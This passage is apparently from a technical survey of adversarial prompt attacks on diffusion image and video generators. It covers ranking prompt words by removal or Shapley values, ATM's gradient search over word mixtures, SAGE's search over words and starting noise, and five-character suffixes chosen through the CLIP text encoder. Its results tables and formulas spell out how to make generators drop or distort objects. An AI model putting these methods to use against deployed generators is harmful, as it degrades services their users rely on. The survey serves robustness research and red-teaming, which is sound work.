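The other two measures start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Nobody can read a picture's probability off the generator's output, so Gao and colleagues used CLIP as a rough model of which pictures belong with a prompt. Writing $q'$ for the changed prompt, $I'$ for a picture from it and $e$ for CLIP's score of how well a picture fits a text, they obtained, up to a constant,

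$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \mathbb{E}\big[-e(I', q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(I'\mid q')\big].$$

The first term rises as the new pictures fit the original prompt less well. The second rises as they become less varied, and estimating it takes far more than a few pictures. Gao and colleagues replaced it with two versions of a lower bound based on CLIP. KL-1 uses how well the new pictures fit the changed prompt, while KL-2 uses how plausible they are without reference to any one prompt.

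### The number of images

The prompt "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky" has ten words. At 15 pictures per prompt, Gao and colleagues' method needs 15 pictures from the full prompt and 150 from the ten shortened ones, or 165 before any attack begins. At 100 runs of the denoiser per picture, that is 16,500 runs. Trying five versions of the top-ranked word takes another 75 pictures. Each additional word in the prompt adds 15 pictures to the ranking, so a 40-word prompt would need 615. All of Gao and colleagues' experiments took about 250 days of computing on one A100 graphics processor.

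An attack would take less computation if it judged each prompt by a single picture. Gao and colleagues tried this with typing errors on 20 prompts from each of two collections, but the attack lowered the CLIP score more when it used the t-test on sets of pictures.

Language models allow a shortcut. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) keeps the model's original response fixed and measures how the removal of a prompt word changes $L$, the average log-probability of the response's tokens:

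$$\Delta_i = \big|L(q_{\setminus i}) - L(q)\big|.$$

Each word takes only one pass over existing text, because the model never has to write a new response. A diffusion model doesn't give such a probability directly, but someone who can run its denoiser can do something similar. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (2023) adds noise to a fixed picture and compares how accurately the denoiser predicts that noise with and without a word, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. An attacker who sees only finished pictures can't make this comparison.

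### What the attack achieved

Gao and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion with 100 prompts from each of four collections. ChatGPT wrote the first collection, users of image generators wrote the second (DiffusionDB), and the other two consist of image captions. The table gives the results for typing errors with the t-test as the objective. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity multiplied by 100, and each prompt sent to Stable Diffusion counts as one query, however many images it generates.

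| Prompts | Words per prompt | CLIP score before | CLIP score after | Character edits | Queries | Success by human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10.41 | 27.61 | 23.21 | 2.92 | 19.43 | 84.34% |
| DiffusionDB | 10.62 | 29.17 | 22.70 | 2.29 | 17.25 | 76.64% |
| LAION-COCO | 9.17 | 27.54 | 21.73 | 2.08 | 14.77 | 80.21% |
| SBU Corpus | 11.69 | 24.99 | 19.65 | 2.97 | 21.19 | 84.34% |

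On the ChatGPT prompts, an average attack used 19.43 queries, more than half of them to rank the words. The remaining nine are enough to try five versions of each of about two words. At 15 pictures per query, the whole attack takes about 291 pictures.

The fall in CLIP score is weaker evidence than the human ratings, because the attack uses a t-test to choose words and misspellings by how much they lower the CLIP similarity to the original prompt. A lower CLIP score afterwards is partly a result of that selection. Three people rated how well the pictures fitted the original prompt before and after the attack. Gao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the rating fell by more than one point, and left out prompts for which it rose by more than one point. They give no success rate for pairs of pictures from the same unaltered prompt, which would show how often ratings fall that far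 without an attack.

The measured size of the effect also depends on whether CLIP scores or human ratings are used. With sound-alike spellings on the ChatGPT prompts, the t-test version lowered the CLIP score by 4.94 and succeeded 86.16% of the time by human rating. The MMD version lowered the CLIP score by only 1.53 but still succeeded 80.02% of the time. A small fall in CLIP score can therefore go with a change that people notice. The two versions stopped under different conditions, so these results don't show which objective is better.

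In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues compared the four objectives with random alterations at different perturbation rates. On the ChatGPT prompts, at rates below 50%, the CLIP score fell more than twice as fast with MMD, KL-2 or the t-test as with random alterations, for both typing errors and look-alike characters. KL-1 did little better than random alterations. It rewards images that match the altered prompt, and CLIP's encoding of a misspelt prompt may poorly predict the image the generator produces from it.

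This comparison doesn't isolate the value of ranking, because the attack also picks the best of five misspellings. On the SBU captions, random alterations did less damage than the other methods even at a perturbation rate of 100%, when the order of the words no longer matters. The other methods' advantage there must come mainly from choosing the misspellings. Gao and colleagues also made random alterations to words that seemed important to people, and many of the pictures stayed correct. The choice of misspelling may explain that failure as well as the choice of word.

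### A test of the ranking itself

Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *T2VAttack*, come closer to testing the ranking. They attacked text-to-video generators and gave each word the score

$$s_i = f\big(G(q)\big) - f\big(G(q_{\setminus i})\big),$$

where $G$ is the generator and $f$ is either the match between the video and the original prompt or the amount of motion in the video. Unlike MMD, this score has a sign. A word whose removal improves the match gets a negative score and drops to the bottom of the list, whereas MMD would rank it by the size of the change.

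They then applied four kinds of edit at the first word of each prompt and at the top-ranked word. The table gives the average fall in the match score for ModelScope, an early video generator built on Stable Diffusion. The score before the attack was 81.1.

| Edit | First word | Top-ranked word |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | 2.4 | 21.8 |
| Replace it with a random word | 4.0 | 21.6 |
| Swap it with another word | 3.3 | 7.9 |
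| Insert a random word before it | 25.1 | 23.3 |

The deletion result is close to circular, since the top-ranked word is by definition the one whose deletion does the most damage. The replacement result is better evidence because the ranking doesn't use replacement. Many of the example prompts start with "a", so the first word is a weak baseline, but Li and colleagues report that deleting or replacing words at other positions also had negligible effects.

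Ranking didn't help with insertion. Adding a word at the very start did slightly more damage than first looking for the most important position. The full version of this insertion attack tries 64 candidate words and keeps the most damaging one. With 32 candidates, the fall was 20.3. The ranking attack, which replaces up to three words with synonyms, produced a fall of 24.4 with an average of 34.3 queries, so ranking may still help when an attacker can make only a few queries.

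Queries to video generators are slow. Li and colleagues report that HunyuanVideo, a much larger generator, takes up to 50 minutes to make one video at its highest quality. At that rate, ranking the words of a ten-word prompt using one video per version would take more than nine hours.

### Words that repeat each other

Removing words one at a time gives misleading scores when two words have the same effect on the image. If a prompt mentions a bed and a mattress, the generator may draw much the same thing when either word is missing. Both words then score close to zero, even though removing both would remove the bed from the image.

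*DiffusionPID* (Zawar, Dewan and colleagues, 2024) studied such overlaps in Stable Diffusion 2.1 by estimating how much information two words share about each part of a picture. "Bed" and "mattress" shared a lot in the region of the bed. Words that aren't synonyms can overlap too. For a prompt with a laptop and a mouse, deleting "mouse" hardly changed the picture, while deleting "laptop" changed it drastically. In another picture, the generator had given a giraffe a cow's face, and deleting "cow" made little difference. These individual examples don't show how common the problem is.

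A word can also repeat what the generator would draw by default. In "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky", removing "green" will probably change little, because grass is usually green, but replacing it with "purple" could recolour half the picture. A word with a low removal score can therefore still be a good target for replacement.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with repetition by considering every combination of words. Let $v(S)$ measure how closely the pictures from a set of words $S$ match those from the full prompt. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

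$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq \{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This equals the average improvement from adding the word, over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time. Leave-one-out removal measures that improvement only when the word is added last.

Take the two words "bed" and "mattress", and suppose that either alone gives the full picture, so that $v$ is 0 with no words and 1 with one word or both. If "bed" comes first, it adds 1 and "mattress" adds 0. If "mattress" comes first, the contributions are the other way round. Each word therefore gets

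$$\phi = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = \tfrac12,$$

where removal gave both of them zero.

Now take two words that need each other. In "baseball bat", the word "baseball" tells the generator to draw sports equipment instead of the animal, and Zawar and colleagues found that the two words together carried much information that neither carried alone. Suppose $v$ is 1 with both words and 0 otherwise. Removing either word destroys the picture, so each gets a removal score of 1. The Shapley value is again one half each:

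$$\phi = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = \tfrac12.$$

Shapley values give "bed" and "mattress" the same scores as "baseball" and "bat", although an attacker has to alter both words in the first pair and only one in the second. Removing words two at a time would distinguish the two kinds of pair. A ten-word prompt has 45 pairs, so at 15 pictures per pair this would add 675 pictures to the original 165.

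An exact Shapley calculation requires far more pictures. Ten words have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets, including the empty prompt, which takes 15,360 pictures at 15 per prompt. The attacker can instead sample a few random orders in which to remove the words. Each order needs at most nine new prompts, since all orders share the full and empty prompts, so 20 orders take up to 2,730 pictures. Many of the subsets are also fragments such as "red on a", which are rare in the generator's training data, so the resulting pictures may be poor evidence of how it handles the full sentence.

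### Changes to grammar and to neighbouring words

Deleting even one word can break the prompt's grammar. Without "ball", the example prompt becomes "A red on green grass under a blue sky", so the score for "ball" reflects the broken grammar as well as the lost meaning. The prompt is still grammatical without "red", so the two scores don't measure quite the same thing.

Deleting a word also changes how the text encoder represents the other words. In CLIP, each word's vector depends on that word and the ones before it, so a deletion changes the vectors of all later words, which also move to earlier positions. In T5, each vector depends on the whole prompt, so a deletion can change the vectors of earlier words too.

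Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, separated these effects by encoding the full prompt first and removing tokens afterwards. If $h_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $p_i$ the vector of a padding token, which carries no content, the generator receives

$$\tilde t_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is kept}\\ p_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The vectors of the remaining tokens do not change. The experiments covered two versions of FLUX as well as SDXL-Turbo and SANA, and the main results come from FLUX-schnell.

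Kaplan and colleagues first generated pictures from single tokens. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the vector for "Gate" was enough to produce the bridge. Among names and phrases of two or more tokens, 52% of the tokens did not produce the right object by themselves. The team then masked all such tokens in 339 prompts. When the original picture had matched the prompt, the new one still did in about 98% of cases, and the overall failure rate fell from 16.5% to 13%. An attacker could still do damage by misspelling one of these tokens, because this changes the prompt before encoding and may affect the tokens that do produce the object.

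They also found that one item in a prompt had affected another's vector in 10.65% of 15,950 pairs. For example, the vector for "pool" produced a pool table in "a pool by a table" but a swimming pool in "a pool by a chair". The figure is approximate because a vision-language model judged the pictures, and it was right in 81% of the cases of this kind that people checked.

The two kinds of removal can disagree on a phrase like "pool table". Deleting "table" from the text should change the picture to a swimming pool, so the word gets a high score. Masking the vector for "table" after encoding leaves the vector for "pool" unchanged, so the picture may still show a pool table. Masking is better for finding which vector carries an object. Deletion from the text is closer to the attack when choosing a word to misspell, because a misspelling also makes the encoder process the whole prompt again.

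### Removal on newer generators

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to rank prompt words by removal or Shapley values on a current text-to-image generator. Kaplan and colleagues masked tokens on FLUX to find redundant ones, but did not rank words for an attack. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) gives each word in an instruction a weight by testing many variants of the instruction, but it uses Instruct-Pix2Pix, an image editor from 2022.

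Work on Shapley values has had other aims. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) applies them to text-to-image models but divides the credit among contributors to the training data, such as artists. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores tokens for language models by finding exact matches between them. According to the paper, the method doesn't extend to image generation because finding such matches in images is an unsolved problem.

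Another approach needs no test images. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026), which selects good seeds for FLUX.1, asks a language model once per prompt to name up to three words for the main objects. These are words a reader would expect to matter, and they may differ from those that affect the generator's output.

The best evidence on whether removal works with newer text encoders comes from the video attacks. Li and colleagues ranked words by removal and replaced up to three with synonyms. The match score fell by 24.4 points on ModelScope, which uses CLIP, by 27.1 on CogVideoX and 25.6 on Open-Sora, which use T5, and by 24.2 on HunyuanVideo, which uses a Llama language model. In one CogVideoX example, changing "drinking" to "drink" in a prompt about a panda in a café removed the panda from the video. The method therefore isn't limited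 to CLIP, but the main results don't compare it with replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms, so they don't show how much the ranking contributed.

Recent tests on still images have used other methods to choose edits. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) used the text encoder to choose character edits for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) applied natural variations in wording to the prompts of several text-to-image models and compared the CLIP scores before and after. It did not select the variations for the damage they do, so its scores may understate the damage possible from an attack that ranks words first.

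## Choosing words with gradients through the whole generator

Removing words one at a time shows where a prompt is sensitive, but not which new word would do the most damage there. An attacker who has the model's weights can use a gradient to look for that word instead of trying every token. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models (ATM), which backpropagates an image classifier's loss through the generator to the words. In one example, the attack added "and a feather" to "a photo of a silver salmon", and Stable Diffusion drew a feather with the outline of a salmon.

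### Replacing words with weighted mixtures

Since a word can't change by a small amount, ATM puts a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary at each position. The weights come from a selection matrix $W$, which has one row per position and one column per word. With ten positions and a vocabulary the size of CLIP's, $W$ has nearly half a million entries. To lengthen a prompt, the attack adds rows to the end of $W$.

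The Gumbel-softmax turns a row of scores into weights. For every word $i$ at position $k$, the program draws a random number $g_{k,i}$ from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the word's score and computes

$$p_{k,i} = \frac{\exp\big((W_{k,i}+g_{k,i})/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((W_{k,j}+g_{k,j})/\tau\big)}.$$

The text encoder then receives $\sum_i p_{k,i}E_i$, where $E_i$ is the input vector of word $i$. With Gumbel noise, the chance that word $i$ has the highest total equals its probability under an ordinary softmax of the scores. Each row of $W$ therefore defines a probability distribution over words, and adding the noise samples a word from it. The temperature $\tau$ determines how close the mixture is to that single sampled word.

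Take the last word of "a photo of a bat and a ...", with a vocabulary of "ball", "cave" and "tree" and scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. An ordinary softmax gives them probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. If the random numbers happen to be 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3, the totals are 1.2, 1.6 and −0.3, and "cave" wins this draw. The weights depend on the temperature:

| Temperature | ball | cave | tree |
|---|---|---|---|
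| 1 | 0.368 | 0.549 | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | 0.305 | 0.679 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.000 |

At a temperature of 1 the encoder receives a vector that matches no word, while at 0.1 it receives one very close to the vector for "cave". A low temperature is better in this respect, because a real prompt contains only real words. But at 0.01 the weight of "ball" would be about $4\times10^{-18}$, and almost no gradient would reach its score.

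Let $h$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixed vector. The gradient for the score of word $j$ is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{k,j}} = \frac{p_{k,j}}{\tau}\Big(E_j\cdot h - \sum_i p_{k,i}\,E_i\cdot h\Big).$$

Suppose $E_j\cdot h$ is −2 for "ball", 0 for "cave" and 2 for "tree", so moving towards "ball" lowers the loss. At temperature 1, the three gradients are −0.526, 0.314 and 0.211. With ATM's learning rate of 0.3, one plain gradient step changes the scores to 1.158, 0.406 and −0.063, and the chance of drawing "ball" next time rises from 50.6% to 56.6%. "Ball" becomes more likely even though "cave" won the draw, because one backward pass gives a gradient for every word in the vocabulary. A word that fills the position alone can still lower the loss less than its gradient suggested.

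### What ATM is given and what it looks for

The researchers specify the object that the picture should show and the position of the word that names it, so ATM doesn't identify the important word itself. In "a photo of a silver salmon", a mask keeps "salmon" fixed while ATM searches for other words that displace the salmon. It adjusts all the remaining positions together rather than ranking them.

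The main part of the loss compares the wanted class $y$ with its strongest rival:

$$\ell = \max\Big(0,\; f_y(I') - \max_{i\neq y} f_i(I') + \kappa\Big).$$

Here $f_i(I')$ is the logit that a CLIP classifier gives to class $i$ for the new picture, and the margin $\kappa$ is 30. If the salmon has a logit of 28 and the best rival 22, the loss is 36, and it reaches zero only when a rival leads by 30. CLIP logits in Du and colleagues' plots lie roughly between 12 and 30, so a lead of 30 is practically out of reach and the search goes on pushing after the label has changed. (Their formula for the full objective calls for maximising this loss, but their algorithm minimises it, as the attack requires.)

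Two further terms keep the new prompt readable and close to the original. The fluency term uses a language model to predict each word from the words before it, and penalizes unlikely ones. If the model gives "ball" a probability of 0.6 and "tree" 0.1, the penalty is 0.51 for "ball" and 2.30 for "tree". The similarity term uses BERTScore, which matches each word of the original prompt with the closest word in the new one and averages the similarities, giving rare words more weight.

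The similarity term probably has no effect when the attack only adds words at the end, as it does in the short-prompt examples. The vectors for BERTScore come from the same language model, which processes text from left to right, as CLIP's text encoder does. Each original word therefore keeps the same vector and has a perfect match, so the penalty is zero.

After 100 search steps, ATM draws 100 candidate prompts from $W$, generates a picture from each and keeps the prompts whose pictures the classifier assigns to another class. The whole procedure generates 200 pictures per starting prompt.

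### The cost of an exact gradient

Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate values of every layer, from every run of the denoiser, until the backward pass. In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) ran standard projected gradient descent on the starting noise as a baseline. To fit it on a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, they had to use 16-bit numbers and skip the gradients for the model's weights. A program can save more memory by storing only the latent at each step and recomputing the other values during the backward pass, which adds roughly one forward run per step.

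Besides using a lot of memory, backpropagating through many denoising steps can make the gradient vanish. The gradient that reaches the starting noise is a product of one factor per step. If each step shrank it by a fifth, 33% would be left after five steps and 0.001% after 50. Liu and colleagues say a direct attack on the noise fails because of such vanishing gradients.

A search for words can backpropagate through fewer steps, because even the last steps of generation give a usable gradient. Liu and colleagues take the gradient from step 5, counting back from the finished picture. Du and colleagues describe no such shortcut. Their attack ran 100 search steps for each of 1,000 classes, so each set of prompts required 100,000 pictures and a backward pass for every picture.

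### How often ATM succeeded

Du and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion with one short and one long prompt for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each short prompt was "A photo of" followed by the class name. ChatGPT wrote the long ones, up to 77 tokens, and people checked them. The similarity in the table is the cosine between CLIP's embeddings of the original and altered prompts.

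| Prompts | Changes | Success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Random | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| Short | ATM | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Long | Random | 41.4% | 0.94 |
| Long | ATM | 81.2% | 0.84 |

On short prompts, using the gradient beat random changes by 12 points, though random changes already broke most of the prompts. On long prompts the gap was 40 points, but ATM also changed those prompts more than random changes did. A shorter search of 50 steps gives a fairer comparison, because it left the long prompts closer to the originals than random changes did, at a similarity of 0.97. It still succeeded for 68.7% of classes, so the gradient does seem to find better words on long prompts.

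A single candidate succeeds if the classifier's top label for its picture isn't the wanted class, and the success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by 1,000. The paper doesn't specify how many of a class's 100 candidates must succeed for the class to count. If one is enough, the 91.1% success rate means that ATM found at least one successful candidate for 91.1% of classes, which is weak evidence of how reliably a given prompt fails.

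The classifier's own mistakes can also count as successful attacks. The CLIP model that Du and colleagues used recognised only 82.0% of pictures from unaltered short prompts and 78.8% from long ones, so about one picture in five would count as a success with no attack at all. To address this, they also used three classifiers together and counted an attack as failed if any of them still recognised the object. At least one classifier recognised 92.3% of the unaltered short-prompt pictures and 90.4% of the long-prompt ones. Under this stricter rule, they report success rates of 91.1% on short prompts, the same as before, and 81.8% on long ones. The long-prompt rate is slightly above the original 81.2%, which is impossible under a stricter rule if the pictures are the same, so at least one of the numbers needs correcting or comes from a new set.

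A vote among the classifiers doesn't help with pictures that show two objects. Many altered prompts add a second object, as in "a photo of a zebra and a giraffe". If the generator draws both animals well and the classifiers label the picture "giraffe", the attack counts as a success even though the picture shows exactly what the new prompt describes.

Du and colleagues also varied the search on the long prompts:

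| Search steps | Fluency term | Similarity term | Success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | yes | yes | 68.7% | 0.97 |
| 100 | yes | yes | 81.2% | 0.84 |
| 150 | yes | yes | 67.2% | 0.82 |
| 100 | no | no | 91.3% | 0.37 |
| 100 | no | yes | 89.8% | 0.51 |
| 100 | yes | no | 81.7% | 0.79 |

They attribute the fall at 150 steps to overfitting. Since they chose 100 steps from these results, the 81.2% is the best of three settings, and a different number of steps might work better for other prompts. The fluency term is responsible for most of the improvement in prompt similarity and nearly all of the drop in success. Adding the similarity term to it lowers success by another half a point.

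With DPM-Solver, a faster scheduler, the success rate was 76.5%. Du and colleagues also tried some of the altered prompts on Midjourney and DALL·E 2, two commercial generators whose weights they didn't have. They show pictures that went wrong but give no success rates.

### Four patterns in the damaging words

Du and colleagues examined the successful prompts to find out why one word displaces another. The June 2023 preprint of *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* presented four patterns in the main text. The conference version keeps three there and moves the fourth, word position, to the supplement.

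One pattern involves generation speed, which Du and colleagues define as how fast the unfinished picture comes to resemble the final one. In a long description of a mountain, ATM replaced "peak" with "peafowl", and the picture showed a peafowl and no mountain. To rule out the rest of the sentence as the cause, they encoded "a photo of a mountain" and "a photo of a peafowl" separately and joined the two embeddings. The mountain again almost vanished. They argue that the object generated faster takes over the outline. When they generated pictures of 1,000 classes from the same starting noise, speed varied widely by two measures of similarity, but this doesn't show that speed decides which object dominates the picture. Testing that would mean predicting the dominant object in many pairs from their speeds alone, and they worked through only one pair.

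The evidence that objects with similar outlines blend is better, because it includes an intervention. Du and colleagues generated a silver salmon for the first eight steps, then switched the prompt to a feather. This produced a feather in the shape of the fish, much like the picture from a prompt naming both. When they switched to a magician, no magician appeared, and a prompt naming both the salmon and the magician didn't blend the two. They show other pairs that blend, including a rhino with an armadillo and a weasel with an elephant, but few people would say a weasel and an elephant have similar outlines. The pattern also depends on how similar the outlines must be, and the paper never sets a threshold, so any pair that blends can count as similar.

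Words with two meanings give the clearest case. "A photo of a bat" usually produces the animal, but adding "and a ball" can turn it into a baseball bat. Du and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of three prompts, "bat", "baseball bat" and "bat and a ball". In a plot of their CLIP embeddings, the pictures from the last prompt spread over both of the other groups, so the added words seem to change the meaning in only some pictures. An attention map for one picture also links "bat" to the wooden stick. In another example, adding "and a traitor" to "a photo of a warthog" produced something like a military vehicle or aircraft.

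The evidence on word position is the weakest. In a description of clogs that begins "A type of footwear", replacing "footwear" with "pistol" produced a pistol, while replacing "Dutch" near the end still produced clogs. But the first change makes the sentence describe a type of pistol, so grammar explains the difference just as well as position does. Du and colleagues then listed "cat", "pistol" and "clogs" in all six orders, which removes the grammatical difference, but they show only one picture per order. They report only that replacing the word before the object sometimes matters more and sometimes less than replacing the word after it, which gives an attacker no rule for choosing which word to replace.

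### Searching the starting noise as well

Liu and colleagues' system, SAGE, searches for failures by varying the words of the prompt, the vector of a single added token, and the starting noise. Its prompts begin with "A photo of a" and one of 20 common objects, and it looks for pictures in which that object is missing or badly wrong.

To choose words, SAGE uses a language model to propose at least 100 next words. It optimises a free vector for the next position, with a penalty that pulls the vector towards the nearest proposal, then finds the closest real word and adds it to the prompt. It repeats this up to ten times. The optimisation also includes a second free vector for the position after that, because a word that has little effect by itself can make the prompt easier to break with the following word.

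On Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed a failing prompt in 59.8% of searches, compared with 6.4% for a greedy search that took the proposal with the lowest classifier score. A prompt counted as failing if more than 10 of its 100 pictures failed. On average, people judged 67.5% of the pictures from prompts that met this low threshold to be wrong.

Some damaging words are verbs, which an attacker who considered only nouns would miss. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually works, but replacing "and" with "fighting" left 97% of the pictures without a cat. Stable Diffusion 2.1 treated "fighting fish" as the name of a kind of fish. Stable Diffusion 1.5 didn't do this, so a word that is damaging in one version may be harmless in another. "A cat chasing dogs" failed in 66% of pictures and "a cat playing with dogs" in 29%.

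The added token let SAGE search more widely, because its vector didn't have to match any word. People confirmed a failure in 87.5% of these searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1, under a stricter rule that more than 80% of the pictures must fail. One such vector made the model draw a car for "a photo of a cat", although the altered prompt's CLIP similarity was still higher to the cat prompt (0.742) than to the car prompt (0.546). No user could type this token, so the result shows a weakness in the model rather than a risk from ordinary wording.

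The starting noise needs a different gradient because of the long chain of steps. SAGE looks for a perturbation $d$ of the noise and, during the search only, also mixes it directly into the latent 20 steps before the end:

$$z_{20}^{*} = 0.9\,z_{20} + 0.1\,d.$$

The gradient can then reach $d$ through 20 steps instead of the whole chain. This is the gradient of a slightly different computation from the one under attack, so what counts is whether the picture still fails once SAGE removes the extra connection and changes only the starting noise. It usually did:

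| Attack on the noise of Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Failures confirmed by people | Unlikely noise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projected gradient descent | 12.5% | 75.0% |
| SAGE | 80.7% | 12.7% |

The last column matters because an attack could succeed by producing noise that the generator would never receive in normal use. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether the values still looked like draws from a normal distribution. The test ignores their order, so noise sorted from smallest to largest value would pass, though no random seed would ever produce it.

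Pictures made with ordinary random noise are better evidence, and they show that this kind of failure does occur in ordinary use. For five objects that were easy to break with SAGE, such as an umbrella and a unicycle, the share of pictures unrelated to the prompt was 2.7% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% for version 1.5 and 50.5% for GLIDE, an earlier diffusion model. The rates would presumably be lower for objects chosen at random.

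Damaging noise produced either distorted pictures or natural-looking scenes without the object, such as its usual background. Liu and colleagues found that the distorting noise was surrounded by regions that gave similar distortions, even with other prompts. In those regions the distortion comes from the noise, so a tester who varied only the words would wrongly blame the prompt.

### Failures of the generator and failures of the classifier

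SAGE adds up the object's probability across several models, including an object detector and a classifier trained to withstand corrupted pictures, to avoid merely fooling a classifier. Liu and colleagues found that this group was still sensitive to style changes and fine noise, so they added a classifier trained on edge maps, which contain outlines but no colour or texture.

In a test with 40 searches for each version, people confirmed 13 of 40 apparent failures without the edge classifier and 31 of 40 with it. In the main experiment, about one in five apparent failures from the noise search was still the classifiers' error. Three people rated each picture from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a failure. Du and colleagues report no comparable human check, and their vote combined classifiers that all worked from ordinary pictures.

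Classifiers also miss failures. Given the prompt "a photo of a cat drawing a flower", Stable Diffusion 2.1 tended to produce a drawing of a cat and a flower. The automatic check counted 6% of these pictures as failures, because the cat was there, while people counted 95%. An attack that counts only a missing object as a failure may therefore miss words that disrupt the relation between objects.

### Later searches and newer generators

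Liu and colleagues also tested DeepFloyd, whose text encoder is T5. People confirmed failing prompts in 52.1% of searches, compared with 59.8% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the types of failure differed. For prompts that tested the link between a noun and a verb, 26.5% of DeepFloyd's pictures were bad, compared with 90.4% of Stable Diffusion's. For prompts about particular actions, the shares were 50.1% and 66.3%. A better text encoder seems to help most with grammar, while some actions remain hard to draw.

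*LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (Sagar et al., 2024) uses reinforcement learning with rewards from language models, so it does not need to differentiate the generator. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) searches for the smallest combinations of concepts that make a generator fail, and reports hundreds of thousands of new failures in Stable Diffusion models. Finding the smallest combination shows which words in a failing prompt are needed for the failure, which ATM does not determine.

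ATM would need some redesign to work on a generator such as FLUX. FLUX's two text encoders split text into different tokens, so one row of the selection matrix can't be used directly for both. The gradient should take less compute on fast versions such as FLUX-schnell, which need only one to four denoising steps.

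## Attacking through the text encoder alone

ATM generates a picture at every step of its search and backpropagates through the generation process. An attack that runs only the text encoder takes much less compute. It searches for a prompt whose embedding is far from the original prompt's. The attacker needs the encoder's weights, which for Stable Diffusion 1 are the public CLIP weights, and generates pictures only at the end to check whether the new prompt works.

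### Five characters at the end of a prompt

*A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) adds five characters to the end of a prompt, chosen to make the new embedding as different as possible from the old one. It compares three search methods. Greedy search takes the five characters that lower the cosine similarity most. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the encoder's gradient for 100 steps to select tokens. A genetic algorithm keeps 20 candidate strings and mutates them for 50 generations, so it encodes about 1,000 prompts. An earlier attack cited in the paper needed 10,000 queries to the generator for one adversarial prompt.

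They attacked 20 prompts written by ChatGPT and generated ten pictures from each with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table's first row gives the average CLIP similarity between the pictures and the original prompt. The second row is for a version of the attack that tries to remove one chosen object, and it gives the pictures' similarity to "This is a photo of" followed by that object's name.

| Attack | None | Random characters | Greedy | PGD | Genetic |
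|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the picture | 0.277 | 0.271 | 0.255 | 0.226 | 0.203 |
| Remove an object | 0.229 | 0.223 | 0.204 | 0.189 | 0.186 |

Characters chosen by the genetic algorithm lowered the first score by 0.074, compared with 0.006 for random characters, so the choice of characters matters far more than the presence of a meaningless string.

Reading an adversarial string can suggest the wrong reason for why it works. When one string beginning with "E" was added after the prompt "A black bicycle against a brick wall", the pictures resembled the robot film *WALL-E*. Zhuang and colleagues suspected that "wall" and "E" had combined into the title, so they tested simpler changes. The original string had lowered the score from 0.293 to 0.217, but adding "E" alone gave 0.297, adding "WALLE" gave 0.291, and changing "wall" to "wall-E" gave 0.285. "Wall-E" did sometimes produce a robot,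 but the film's title explains little of the original drop in score.

### Finding the dimensions that carry an object

Zhuang and colleagues call the removal of an object a targeted attack, although the attacker chooses what should disappear and not what should replace it. To remove the man from "A snake and a young man", the attacker needs to know which dimensions of the embedding respond to him. ChatGPT writes $n$ simple sentences that end in "and a young man", and the attacker cuts this phrase from each. If $\tau$ is the text encoder, $s_i$ a full sentence and $s'_i$ the shortened one, the difference between their embeddings is

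$$d_i = \tau(s_i) - \tau(s'_i).$$

The attacker then checks whether the phrase moves each dimension $j$ in the same direction in nearly every sentence:

$$I_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{sign}(d_{i,j})\right| > \epsilon n\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Zhuang and colleagues call the dimensions that pass this sign vote steerable key dimensions. The attack sets all other dimensions to zero and minimises the cosine similarity over the rest, where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry:

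$$\min_{x'}\; \cos\big(\tau(x)\odot I,\; \tau(x')\odot I\big).$$

They used ten pairs and a threshold $\epsilon$ of 0.9, so the signs must add up to more than 9 or less than −9. The sum of ten signs, each +1 or −1, is always even, so all ten must agree.

Take an embedding with four dimensions. The phrase raises the first in all ten sentences, the second in nine and the third in five, and it lowers the fourth in all ten. The sums are 10, 8, 0 and −10, so the attack keeps only the first and fourth dimensions. If the original prompt's embedding is (2, 2, 2, 1), two candidate prompts might compare as follows:

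| Candidate | Embedding | Cosine over all dimensions | Cosine over kept dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2, 2, 2) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| B | (2, −1, 0, 1) | 0.34 | 1.00 |

The untargeted attack would choose B because it changes the embedding more. The attack on the man would choose A because B doesn't change either of his dimensions.

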